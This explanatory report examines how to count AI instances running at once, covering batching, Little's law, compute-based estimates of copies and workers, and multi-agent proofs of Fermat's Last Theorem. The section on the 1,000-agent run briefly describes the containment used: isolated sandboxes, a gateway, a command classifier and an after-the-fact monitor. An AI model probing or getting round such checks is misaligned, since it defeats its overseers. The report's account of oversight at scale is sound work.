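# The number of AI instances running at once: its effects on oversight, risk and work, and whether it can be counted or capped

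## What counts as a running instance

A running instance of an AI model is one copy of the model working on its own task with its own context, meaning the instructions, documents and earlier output that the model draws on as it writes. Once a developer has trained a model, it can run one instance or millions, as long as it has enough chips. All the instances share the same abilities and faults. The number running at once affects how much of their activity people can check and how much human work they could take over. Forecasts of millions of AI workers depend on some version of this number.

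A company that runs one service could truthfully report 375 or 60,000 running instances, depending on what it counts, and neither figure translates directly into a number of employees. Understanding how a server runs a model clears up most of the confusion.

### How one set of weights serves many users

A large language model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Kimi K2.6, an open model, has about a trillion of them. Running the trained model is called inference. Chips use the weights and a text to compute what comes next, one token at a time. A token is about three quarters of an English word.

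Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an estimate of the world's inference capacity, describes two stages of this work. During prefill, the chips process the whole input in parallel and store an intermediate result for every token in the KV cache. During decode, they produce the output one token at a time, using the cache to avoid reprocessing the earlier text. Decode is very wasteful if a server handles one user at a time, because the chips must read the weights from memory again for each new token. For Kimi K2.6, that means moving 500 gigabytes per token.

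The remedy is batching, in which the chip reads the weights once per step for all the requests in the batch, and every request in the decode phase gains a token, according to *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026). By Epoch AI's idealised arithmetic, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips takes about 0.87 milliseconds to read the weights, and each user with an 8,000-token input adds about half a microsecond. A step for 800 users therefore takes roughly one and a half times as long as one for a single user, but yields 800 tokens instead of one. Real racks do worse, and Epoch AI's estimate of a rack's throughput fell by more than a third when it calibrated its model against measurements.

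Early servers waited for every request in a batch to finish before starting another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a batch with one 500-token answer and one 10-token answer, in which the shorter one's slot sat empty for 490 steps. According to *GAUSS* (2026), a system named Orca introduced continuous batching to fix this. After every step, the server removes finished sequences, frees their memory and adds waiting ones, so a batch's membership can change many times a second.

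A *replica* is one loaded set of weights on a group of chips. A *sequence* is one stream of text that a replica is processing at a given moment. Sequences share a replica's weights, so a million "copies" of a model would in practice be a much smaller number of replicas, each working through many separate contexts, which distinguish one instance from another.

How many sequences a replica can usefully hold depends on how long the texts are. In Epoch AI's model, adding users stops raising a rack's throughput at about 870 users when inputs are 8,000 tokens long, and at only 130 when they are 25,000. Sequences in the same batch also slow one another down. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, found that a request with a 10,000-token context took 8 milliseconds per output token when run alone and 14.4 milliseconds after two requests with 128,000-token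 contexts joined its batch.

### Agent sessions and the time they spend waiting

A chatbot's reply occupies a place in a batch for a few seconds. An agent, a model that calls tools, instead acts over many steps. The model reads the context and calls a tool, such as a command line or a file editor. The result goes into the context, the model reads it all again, and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. A single request from a developer led on average to 8.8 calls to the model and 10.8 to tools, and took 4.3 minutes.

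An *agent session* is all of such a continuing task, including the time spent waiting. While a tool runs, a session with no other call in progress has no sequence in any batch, and the replica can use its place for another sequence. A *sub-agent* is an agent session that another session started.

Measurements of the share of time that agents spend in the model range from 3.3% to 98%, and much of the difference depends on whether they include time when nobody is asking the agent for anything. Within a single request, Zhu and colleagues put the share at 41%. *AgentLens* (2026) found between 47% and 78%, depending on the software framework that ran the agent, and *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found 71% to 98% on benchmark tasks, which have no user to take breaks. Over whole sessions, including the time developers spend reading and thinking, the share in Zhu and colleagues' data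 drops to 3.3%. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, measured 5.6% for Deep Research, a Microsoft agent that answers questions through long chains of searches.

Two further counts don't rely on server data. A *configured agent* is any agent in a company's register, whether or not it is running. A *human-equivalent worker* is the amount of AI output that someone judges equal to one person's working day, on tasks the AI can do.

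| Count | Includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas | Loaded sets of weights, busy or idle | How many tasks each one serves |
| Sequences | Streams of text in process right now | Sessions waiting for a tool or a person |
| Agent sessions | Continuing tasks, with their waiting time | How much computing each one uses; one-off replies |
| Sub-agents | Sessions that other sessions started | The lead session |
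| Configured agents | Entries in a register, active or dormant | How many sessions each entry has open; unregistered agents |
| Human-equivalent workers | Output, adjusted for speed and quality | How many separate contexts produced it |

A register is the worst measure of activity because it counts a customer-service agent as one entry, even though that agent may have ten thousand conversations open at noon and none at four in the morning.

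Even the count of replicas, the most physical item in the table, depends partly on convention. vLLM's *Data Parallel Deployment*, documentation for a program that serves models, uses "instances" for separate loaded sets of weights. For some models, these sets have to synchronise at every step, so they are not fully independent. In Ray's *Data parallel attention*, which documents a system for spreading such work over many computers, the setting "num_replicas" counts groups of replicas, so an operator who enters 4 with groups of eight gets 32 replicas.

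Sessions, by contrast, are easy to define but hard to observe from the server. *SMetric* (2026) analysed two large clusters that serve a commercial coding agent. The requests carried no session identifier, so the researchers had to work out afterwards which ones belonged to the same session.

### Number running and number started

Concurrency is the number of instances running at the same moment. It is usually much smaller than the number started in a day or a month. Arya and colleagues recorded 691,293 Deep Research sessions over eight days, of which at most 11,358 were live at once. Microsoft's enterprise chat service started 13.2 million sessions in one day and had about 349,000 live at once.

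Published figures often give only the number of instances started. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of sessions by GitHub's cloud coding agent, shows a peak of about 3,000 new sessions a day in early April 2026 and about 840 a day by September. The number running at once also depends on how long sessions last. If sessions averaged half an hour, 3,000 a day would mean about 62 running at once on average.

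The rule behind that conversion is Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961 for queues of every kind:

*average number running = arrival rate × average duration*, or L = λW.

*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof that L = λW. Suppose a system is empty at the start and end of a period of length T, and let A be the area under a graph of the number of items present over time. The average number present is L = A/T. If N items arrived, the arrival rate is λ = N/T and the average stay is W = A/N. Multiplying these gives λW = (N/T) × (A/N) = A/T = L. Both averages use A because each item adds to the area for as long as it is present, so A is also the total time that items spend in the system. Arrivals need not be steady, and items can be served in any order. The law also holds when items are present at the start or end, provided one counts the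 initial items as arrivals and includes only the time that falls within the period.

Suppose a service starts 2,000 agent sessions a minute, each session lasts 30 minutes on average and spends 40% of that time on model calls, made one at a time, and each replica handles 64 sequences.

- Sessions running: 2,000 × 30 = 60,000
- Sequences in process: 60,000 × 0.4 = 24,000
- Replicas needed: 24,000 ÷ 64 = 375

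The service thus has three defensible instance counts. The 375, plus a margin, is the count needed for buying chips. The 24,000 tracks the load on those chips. The 60,000 is the number of separate lines of activity under way, each with its own context and its own chance to go wrong, and is usually the right count for questions of oversight and coordination.

Counting human-equivalents also requires a judgement about how long a person would take to do the work of a typical session, which can't be read from server logs. The service starts 2.88 million sessions a day. If a typical session did two hours of human work, the daily output would equal 720,000 eight-hour working days. If it did fifteen minutes of human work, the same hardware would produce the equivalent of 90,000.

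The example's result depends heavily on its 30-minute duration, and real durations are badly skewed. In Zhu and colleagues' data the median session lasted 5.1 minutes and the mean session 8.2 hours, because a few developers left sessions open for days. Little's law uses the mean. At 2,000 starts a minute, a mean of 8.2 hours implies 984,000 open sessions, while using the median by mistake would give 10,200. Counting at most an hour of each pause for human input lowers the mean to 1.8 hours and the number of open sessions to 216,000, so a session count is close to meaningless without its rule for idle time. A sequence count hardly needs such a rule, because the load on the chips is the same however pauses are counted. The model generated text for an average of 16.1 minutes per session, so about 32,200 sequences would be in process in either case.

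The law also doesn't give peaks. If the same service took 4,000 starts a minute during busy hours and far fewer at night, it could still average 60,000 sessions over the day while running 120,000 in the afternoon, on 750 replicas. A limit on concurrency would bind in the afternoon. Measuring a peak properly also takes fine-grained records. Arya and colleagues estimated the memory that all live sessions would need at the busiest moment. They found that counting a session in every clock hour it overlapped inflated the estimate by 41%, while using one-minute intervals inflated it by 0.6%.

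### Hard cases

Little illustrates the law with a supermarket that puts radio tags on its shopping carts. He notes that the tags track carts, not customers. A family may share a cart, so the number of carts can differ from the number of customers. Counting AI instances raises the same kind of problem.

In the production coding agent that Chang and colleagues studied, the median session was executing for only 20% of its lifetime. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes and some lasted overnight, but the session kept its files and working environment throughout. The researchers argue that "running" and "finished" are too few categories and propose a third, "waiting". It makes sense to count a session that is waiting for a tool or a sub-agent as running, because it will resume without anybody's help. A session that is waiting for a person can reasonably be dropped from the count after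 a stated time limit, and evidence from Microsoft suggests that an hour is workable. When Arya and colleagues simulated discarding a Deep Research session's cached state after an idle hour, the estimated peak memory fell from 501.8 to 140.8 terabytes, while the share of calls that had to rebuild their context rose only from 4.07% to 4.53%. Few sessions resume after an idle hour, but some do (the longest gap in the data was 7.9 days), so dormant sessions should be reported separately.

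Instances are harder to count when one model hands a context to another. A Deep Research session may call several models, and it passes through an average of 4.5 deployments (a deployment is one serving endpoint for one model). During the busiest hour, Arya and colleagues counted 9,486 sessions but 35,588 distinct session-deployment pairs. A simple handover leaves a single task under way, as before, but it adds to a running total kept for each model. A count of "instances of model X" can therefore rise and fall while the same work continues.

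The context also changes. When a session nears the limit of what the model can read, the agent software has the model write a summary, and work continues from that. Nearly one in ten of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged went through this at least once. If an instance were defined by its exact text, every summary would end one instance and begin another. That count would be useless, so it is better to track the continuing task.

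The counts differ most when one prompt is sampled 100 times. Serving software such as vLLM has a setting for the number of sequences to generate from each prompt, normally one. With it set to 100, a single request fills more than one and a half of the replicas in the worked example. The 100 sequences start from the same context and then diverge. If a program keeps only the best answer, there were 100 sequences but one task, and the human-equivalent output is one answer, presumably a better one. If each sequence goes on to call tools, there are 100 agents, and a monitor (a person or automated system that reviews what they do) has 100 records to read. The right test for counting the sequences as separate instances seems to be whether they can act separately.

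When an agent starts sub-agents, the number of instances running at once depends on timing. If a lead agent runs for an hour and starts 20 sub-agents that run for three minutes each, there are 21 sessions in total. Applying Little's law to the lead and the sub-agents separately and adding the results gives an average of 1 + (20 × 3 ÷ 60) = 2 running at once. The peak is 21 if the lead launches all its sub-agents together, and 2 if it launches them one after another. Records may not show which happened. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions, has separate transcripts for sub-agents only where the coding tool supports them. A log of model calls is no substitute, because a call to a smaller model need not come from a distinct sub-agent, as Arya and colleagues caution.

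### Why training compute and user numbers measure something else

Regulators can already measure an AI system's scale by the computing power used to train the model or by the number of people who use it. Both measures are easier to state in a law than an instance count, but both can stay constant while the number of running instances changes a thousandfold.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and it is fixed once training ends. It roughly indicates what the model can do. The number of instances depends on how many chips the operator later assigns to inference, how long the contexts are and how much work comes in. The same model can run as one replica tonight and 375 tomorrow with no change in its training compute. A small model that takes little compute to train and run may well have more instances than a large one.

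User numbers come closer, because people start most sessions. But the amount of activity per user varies. In Arya and colleagues' data, one message from a user set off an average of 2.49 model calls in the chat service and 9.38 in Deep Research. Some sessions start without a user. In *AgentLogs*, failed automated builds, tests and similar workflow runs triggered 1.9% of sessions, and security, quality or coverage alerts triggered another 0.3%. The gap between user numbers and activity would be widest in internal deployment, where a developer uses its own models inside the company. A developer that ran all 60,000 sessions of the worked example on an unreleased model would have no customers to report.

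## How many instances the available computing power can run

The chips a company can use set an upper limit on how many instances it can run. To a first approximation, the limit is a division:

*number of instances = computing power available for inference ÷ computing power needed per instance*

Published estimates range from about 100,000 for one company to nearly 2 billion for the world. Differences in hardware explain some of that range, but more of it comes from assumptions about how fast each instance runs, how large its model is and how much AI output equals one worker.

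### What goes into the division

Engineers measure computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. To add up different kinds of chips, they convert them into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

An estimate of the available computing power starts with the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and its figures for five leading developers add up to 6.1 million. The world's stock had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. An estimate for the whole world can therefore be about nine times as high as one for OpenAI, the largest single user, even if all other assumptions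 are the same.

Developers divide their chips between inference and research, which includes training. OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. If it stopped all research, it could run about twice as many instances on the same chips.

Chips also rarely work at their rated speed. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's capacity in October 2025, it assumed that inference achieves between 5% and 30% of that speed. This range alone makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of six.

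The bottom of the fraction is the computing power that one instance needs while it is writing, which is the computation per token multiplied by the number of tokens per second. For each token, a model does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter (another word for a weight) that it uses. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion, so each token takes about 64 billion FLOP, plus the computation needed to relate it to the rest of the context.

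Long contexts require more computation per token and also take up memory. In Epoch AI's model of a rack running Kimi K2.6, the stored results for an 8,000-token context fill about 280 megabytes, and the chips have to read them again for every token of output. A 128,000-token context needs sixteen times as much memory. Epoch AI also calculated how much text the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could produce if they ran only this model. Those chips made up roughly 40% of the supply of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Dividing Epoch AI's totals by 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed it assumed users would accept, gives the number of sequences the chips could run at once.

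| Input per request | Output tokens per second, all Blackwell chips | Sequences at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

The same chips can thus run 570 million short conversations or 14 million long ones. The second figure is probably too low for agents, because the calculation assumes that the chips process the whole input of every request from scratch. An agent's context changes little from one step to the next, so a server that has stored the earlier results can skip most of that work. But stored results take up memory, and the research firm SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations strain the capacity of the chips' fast memory, which forces operators to move some of the data to slower kinds.

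### Why a training cluster can run so many copies of its model

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an early estimate of this kind in 2023. He reasoned that a company that has just trained a model still has the chips it used, and can run the model on them. For GPT-4 the calculation went as follows:

- Computing power: 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training ÷ 115 days ≈ 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second
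- Output: 3 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹² FLOP per token = 3 million tokens per second
- Copies: 3 million ÷ 10 tokens per second per copy = 300,000

Davidson had to estimate the computation per token from a guess that the model had about 500 billion parameters. The 10 tokens per second were a deliberately generous allowance for everything a person thinks, says and writes. The 300,000 copies are sequences in the previous section's terms, all generating tokens continuously.

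The number is so large because training involves an enormous amount of text. Let a model have N parameters and let it train on D tokens over T seconds. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token (2 to process the token and 4 to work out how to adjust the weights), so the cluster performs 6ND/T operations a second. Running the model takes 2N operations per token. If each copy writes r tokens a second, then

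*copies = (6ND/T) ÷ (2N × r) = 3D ÷ (T × r)*

By a common rule of thumb, developers should train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 500 billion parameters needs 10 trillion. A single copy writing 10 tokens a second would take about 32,000 years to produce that much text. The cluster processed that many tokens in 115 days of training. Whatever the model's size, running it takes a third as much computation per token as training it, so the same cluster could run roughly 300,000 copies at once at that speed.

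The formula also explains why Davidson expected the number of copies to grow. He assumed that each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data of the one before. Ten times the data means ten times as many copies, so he expected 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

Models did not grow that way. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters per token, fewer than Davidson had assumed for GPT-4. It also estimated that the model produces 19 trillion tokens a day, equivalent to 22 million copies each producing 10 tokens per second. That is seven times Davidson's forecast, but he counted only the copies that could run on the chips used for one training run, and OpenAI serves its users from a larger fleet.

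The method's main weakness is that it assumes chips work as efficiently in inference as in training. They are usually less efficient in inference because of the memory reads that decoding requires.

### From tokens to workers

Any estimate of human-equivalents depends on which measure of human speed it uses, and there are several to choose from. People type about 52 words a minute (1.2 tokens per second) and read about 238 (5.3 tokens per second). Davidson's estimate of 300,000 copies would have been 2.6 million if he had divided by typing speed.

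In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many human-equivalent workers OpenAI could field on tasks its models could already do. To do this, it estimated GPT-5's daily output in two ways. The first was based on hardware. About 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference supply some 10²⁵ FLOP a day, enough for roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens at 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. The second was based on use. About 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, at 4,000 tokens each, make 16 trillion tokens, and business customers' direct access to the model adds perhaps a quarter more. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

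Epoch AI then converted tokens into workers, again in two ways. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, so someone who thinks for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives about 80 million workers. This method treats a GPT-5 token as equal in value to a token of human thought.

The alternative estimate used tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. Eight hours of such work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so the estimate is between 2.4 and 24 million workers. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 30,000 tokens in an hour, so GPT-5 needed between 3 and 33 times as many. The ratio depends on the task, and GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens to translate a text than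 a person would get through in thinking while translating it.

The combined estimate had a median of 7 million workers and a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Most of that spread comes from converting tokens into workers. An output of 19 trillion tokens equals 80 million workers if the conversion is based on human thinking speed, but 2.4 million if it is based on the most token-intensive of METR's tasks, a difference of a factor of 33. The hardware-based estimate of output is uncertain by a factor of about ten. Better data on how many tokens a day's work takes would therefore narrow the interval more than better data on OpenAI's chips.

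An older method divides computing power by that of the human brain, which Epoch AI takes to be 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. By this method, OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day supports only about 100,000 workers, some 70 times fewer than the median. (Epoch AI describes the gap as 500-fold, which doesn't match its own figures.) Part of the gap arises because the brain method reserves computing power for each worker around the clock. Counting eight-hour days instead would triple the result. The rest arises because the method counts everything a brain does, including sight and movement, even if the job doesn't need them, while a language model drafting a contract uses only the operations that its own parameters require. The brain figure might be a reasonable estimate for a machine that could replace a person entirely, but it is a poor guide to the computing power needed for tasks that models already do.

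### What a larger model would cost to run

For a model that does not exist yet, a forecaster must also guess how the cost of running it will grow. Suppose that a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, nearly 7,000 times as much as in Davidson's calculation, and then uses the same chips to run it. The cluster performs 2.3 × 10²² FLOP per second. At 10 tokens per second per copy, the usual assumptions give very different results:

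| Assumed cost of running the model | Copies |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to training compute | 350,000 |
| Equals a human brain, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 23 million |
| Rises with the square root of training compute, as Davidson assumed | 28 million |
| Stays at Davidson's figure for GPT-4, 10¹² FLOP per token | 2.3 billion |

The first assumption is the hardest to defend, because it implies that developers keep enlarging their models without adding training data. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for the last one in 2024, on the grounds that GPT-4 had become cheaper to use than GPT-3 was at release. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's size suggests that he was more accurate than those who expected costs to rise with each generation.

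Even if the computing power used per token stays flat, the amount used per task can rise, because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a model matches a person only by writing ten times as many tokens, the 2.3 billion copies do the work of 230 million people, although the number of sequences is still 2.3 billion.

### Trading copies for speed

A company can also run fewer copies and make each one faster. Dean (2025) works through this tradeoff in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about a rapid path to superintelligence. Dean starts from memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read stored data, because it usually limits how fast a model can generate text.

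The example has 1,000 advanced inference chips of a kind that Dean expected in 2027. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory and can read 720 terabytes a second. The model has 10 trillion parameters, which fill 5 terabytes, and contexts average 20,000 tokens.

The number of copies is highest when each chip holds its own set of weights and 440 contexts. The chip must read all of this, about 16 terabytes, to generate one more token for each copy, and it can do so 45 times a second. Across all the chips, that makes 440,000 copies, each generating 45 tokens per second.

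The operator makes the copies fast by spreading each set of weights over ten chips and giving it only ten contexts. Each step then requires reading just 5.3 terabytes, split among the ten chips. This setup runs 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second.

At this extreme, each copy runs 30 times faster, but there are 440 times fewer copies, so total output falls from 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. Output falls because each read of the weights is shared by ten copies, instead of 440 in the crowded arrangement.

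A smaller model would improve the trade-off between the number of copies and their speed. Suppose the weights took up 1 terabyte instead of 5, with contexts of the same size. By the same arithmetic, a chip in the crowded arrangement could hold 600 copies, about a third more, at the same speed. The fast copies would run more than four times faster if communication between the chips could keep up. A smaller model would probably also need less memory for each context, which would allow still more copies.

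Measurements on existing hardware show a milder trade-off between the speed and number of agents at ordinary speeds. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions and adds simulated agents until the system can no longer keep them at a set speed. The contexts average about 27,000 tokens. With the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, NVIDIA reported 61,400 agents per megawatt of chip power on its GB300 systems at 30 tokens per second, and the trade outlet Forkast reported 91,507 at 20. Multiplying agents by speed gives about 1.8 million tokens per second per megawatt in both cases, so in this range a company that accepts agents a third slower can run about 50% more of them.

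NVIDIA's figures also work out at 57.5 agents per GB300 chip, against 1.4 on the older H200. The comparison probably overstates the newer chip's advantage, since NVIDIA tuned the GB300 set-up itself, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 one. The GB300 figure is still a useful check on the world totals. About 1.5 million GB300 chips existed at the end of 2025, and at 57.5 agents each they could have run 86 million agents. That is consistent with the 170 million sequences that Epoch AI's model implies for all Blackwell chips at a similar context length.

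The simulated agents wait about a second for a typical tool and never wait for a person. Real sessions have long pauses, so the same chips could support far more of them, provided the operator has somewhere to store their contexts.

Artificial Analysis used to report the number of agents as its main result. Its current *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* instead plots total tokens per second against the speed that each request receives. Buyers can use that curve to work out how many agents the hardware can run once they have decided how fast each agent should be.

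### The AI 2027 forecast and what has happened since

Dean used this kind of calculation to forecast that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. Dean puts that speed at 500 words per second, which implies that humans think at 600 words a minute, compared with the 380 that Epoch AI uses.

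The forecast's detailed table gives lower figures than the headline, with 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens per second in the last quarter of 2027. The headline has both more copies and faster ones, so the two estimates cannot be alternative ways of using the same chips. The headline's total output is about 2.6 times the table's.

Dean expects the company to choose the 6% figure. With so many AI researchers available, the scarce resource would be computing power for testing their ideas, and Dean expects experiments to take 35% of the total. The company could run more copies, but the extra ones would mostly wait for their experiments to run.

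The parts of the forecast that concern hardware can already be compared with later estimates.

| | Dean's forecast, April 2025 | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | More than 15 million |
| Leading company's chips during 2025 | 1 million H100-equivalents on average | OpenAI: from 0.39 to 1.7 million over the year |
| Leading company's spending on computing power, 2026 | $30–40 billion | OpenAI: about $50 billion committed |
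| Annual growth in new computing power | 2.2 to 2.4 times | About 2.5 times |

The figures for OpenAI come from Epoch AI's work on chip users. The growth rate comes from *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, in which Josh You tracked the chips sold each quarter since 2024. The forecast has been fairly accurate so far, though slightly too low on spending and growth.

The forecast of a million copies depends on chip design and model size as well as the number of chips. Dean assumed that by late 2027 the leading company would have designed its own inference chip with 200 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. The forecast also assumes that the company could shrink a superintelligent model to 2 trillion parameters. Neither assumption has been tested yet.

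Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* gives some evidence of how much AI labour a leading company uses for its own research. It values the researchers' use at the prices that outside customers pay. Dean expected the share of computing power that goes to running AI researchers to rise only from 3% in 2025 to 4% in 2026. Use that doubles every month would soon outgrow that forecast, but such growth, 4,000-fold a year, cannot last long. The dollar value also does not show what share of OpenAI's chips the use takes up.

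### How fast capacity is growing

The number of agents that the world's chips can run is growing faster than the chips' raw computing power. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the number of agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026, while computing power grew by a factor of 2.6. Each unit of computing power could therefore serve about 77% more agent work than a year earlier.

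Newer chips account for much of the difference. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that inference performance can improve much more than a chip's rated operations per second would suggest. Capacity has also recently risen faster than the 3.4 times a year that Epoch AI modelled in May 2026 for a fixed model and context length. An estimate that converts computing power into agents at last year's rate will already be too low.

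If OpenAI's computing capacity had grown 4.6-fold in the year after October 2025, in line with the world's, the median estimate of 7 million human-equivalent workers would now be about 32 million, with an interval from about 2 million to 1.4 billion. This assumes that OpenAI's models still need as much computing power per task as GPT-5 did, which is unlikely to be exactly right.

The newest estimate, from Li and Bye (2026) in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, covers the whole world. It starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, because that memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye convert the shipments into a number of GB300-equivalent chips and estimate how many agents those chips could support. The computing power produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most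 capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the upper bound as nearly 2 billion. The total therefore varies by a factor of ten or more on the same hardware, depending on the model. Delays in building data centres could also mean that these numbers are reached later.

Whether so many agents actually run depends on demand. Epoch AI estimated demand in May 2026 from the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees had used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens per person per day, and Apple reportedly allowed some engineers up to $300 worth a day. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used tokens at rates between those two, together they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. The Blackwell chips could supply that with short contexts, but would struggle with the 128,000-token contexts that coding agents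 often reach.

Demand also appeared to be growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as Epoch AI expected supply to grow. The comparison is rough because some of the growth may come from smaller models, which need fewer chips per token. But shortages had already begun to affect customers, and Anthropic had cut users' quotas at peak hours.

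## What large teams of copies have achieved

A company cannot work out how much its agents would get done just from the number its chips can run. The large teams developers have described had about 1,000 to 10,000 agents, and their clearest successes are in mathematics, where a computer can check the result. But single agents have solved hard problems too, and on some tasks a team does worse than one agent alone. The benefit of extra copies depends mostly on whether the work divides into parts and whether a good answer is easy to recognise.

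### Two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic has had agent teams of very different sizes work on formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that the equation *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when the exponent *n* is larger than 2, and Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. Formalising the proof means rewriting it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A Lean proof must include all the steps that mathematicians skip, and much of the background theory had not yet been written in Lean.

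The early attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents had some success at first, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that they also duplicated work, and describes the platform that solved the problem. The platform kept a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements its proof relied on. Any agent could split a statement into pieces, and the others could look up which pieces were ready to work on. Each statement and its proof compiled separately, so agents could work in parallel without editing the same files.

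In August 2026, dozens of agents using this platform finished the proof in 11 days. They wrote about 6 billion output tokens and 13 million lines of Lean. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* shows about 2,100 theorems proved by the second day, more than 10,000 by the sixth and 29,511 in the finished proof. The pace rose from roughly 1,000 theorems a day to nearly 4,000, perhaps because each split of the work gave the agents more pieces to work on at once. Agents usually checked that a statement was true before others tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early. They also checked plans, and on the fourth day one found that a lemma another agent had expected to take days depended on a theorem the project had estimated would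 take months.

The finished proof contains a lot of repetition. About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word, and about a fifth of all lines are verbatim copies. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. This repetition was partly a result of letting agents work on each piece in isolation.

The 1,000-agent team later reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or direction from a researcher, according to Martin (2026) in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. In the prompt, the lead was told to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were told to expect work from the lead and to ask if a task was unclear. The software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to keep going.

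Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with a command line, a file editor, Lean and Lean's main mathematical library. Earlier, when the agents shared a single machine, the limit was about 100 agents. The researchers had to stop or restart more than half of their 100-agent runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Separate machines removed that limit, but the agents then needed another way to see one another's work, so they used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record what they had finished. Completed proofs went into a shared code repository, where a grader checked them.

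The sandboxes had no internet access and connected only to a gateway, which passed requests to the model, the database and the repository. A classifier screened commands and file changes in advance, and a separate monitor later reviewed everything the agents had done, so the amount of checking grew with the team's activity.

| | August run | 1,000-agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1 lead and 999 helpers |
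| Model | Internal model comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, with occasional human direction | Lead agent, database and code repository |
| Starting material | The theorem's statement and public Lean projects | 60 statements to prove, definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the August proof |

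The larger team was about nine times as fast, but its size can explain only part of that. It needed a third as many tokens, which accounts for a factor of three. The other factor of three comes from writing speed. The 1,000 agents together produced about 19,400 tokens a second, while the August team, which was less than a tenth the size, produced about 6,300. Each of the 1,000 agents averaged only 19 tokens a second, so they probably spent much of their time waiting for Lean to check a file or for another agent to finish something.

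The saving in tokens has several possible causes. The model was newer, the tools were different, and the agents started with 47 lemmas that the August team had had to prove and a list of 59 milestones on the way to the theorem. To measure the effect of team size, Anthropic would have to give teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents the same model, tools and lemmas. That seems affordable, since the 1,000-agent team's output would cost a customer about $80,000, plus input, at the list price of $40 per million output tokens in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

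### Larger teams and other kinds of work

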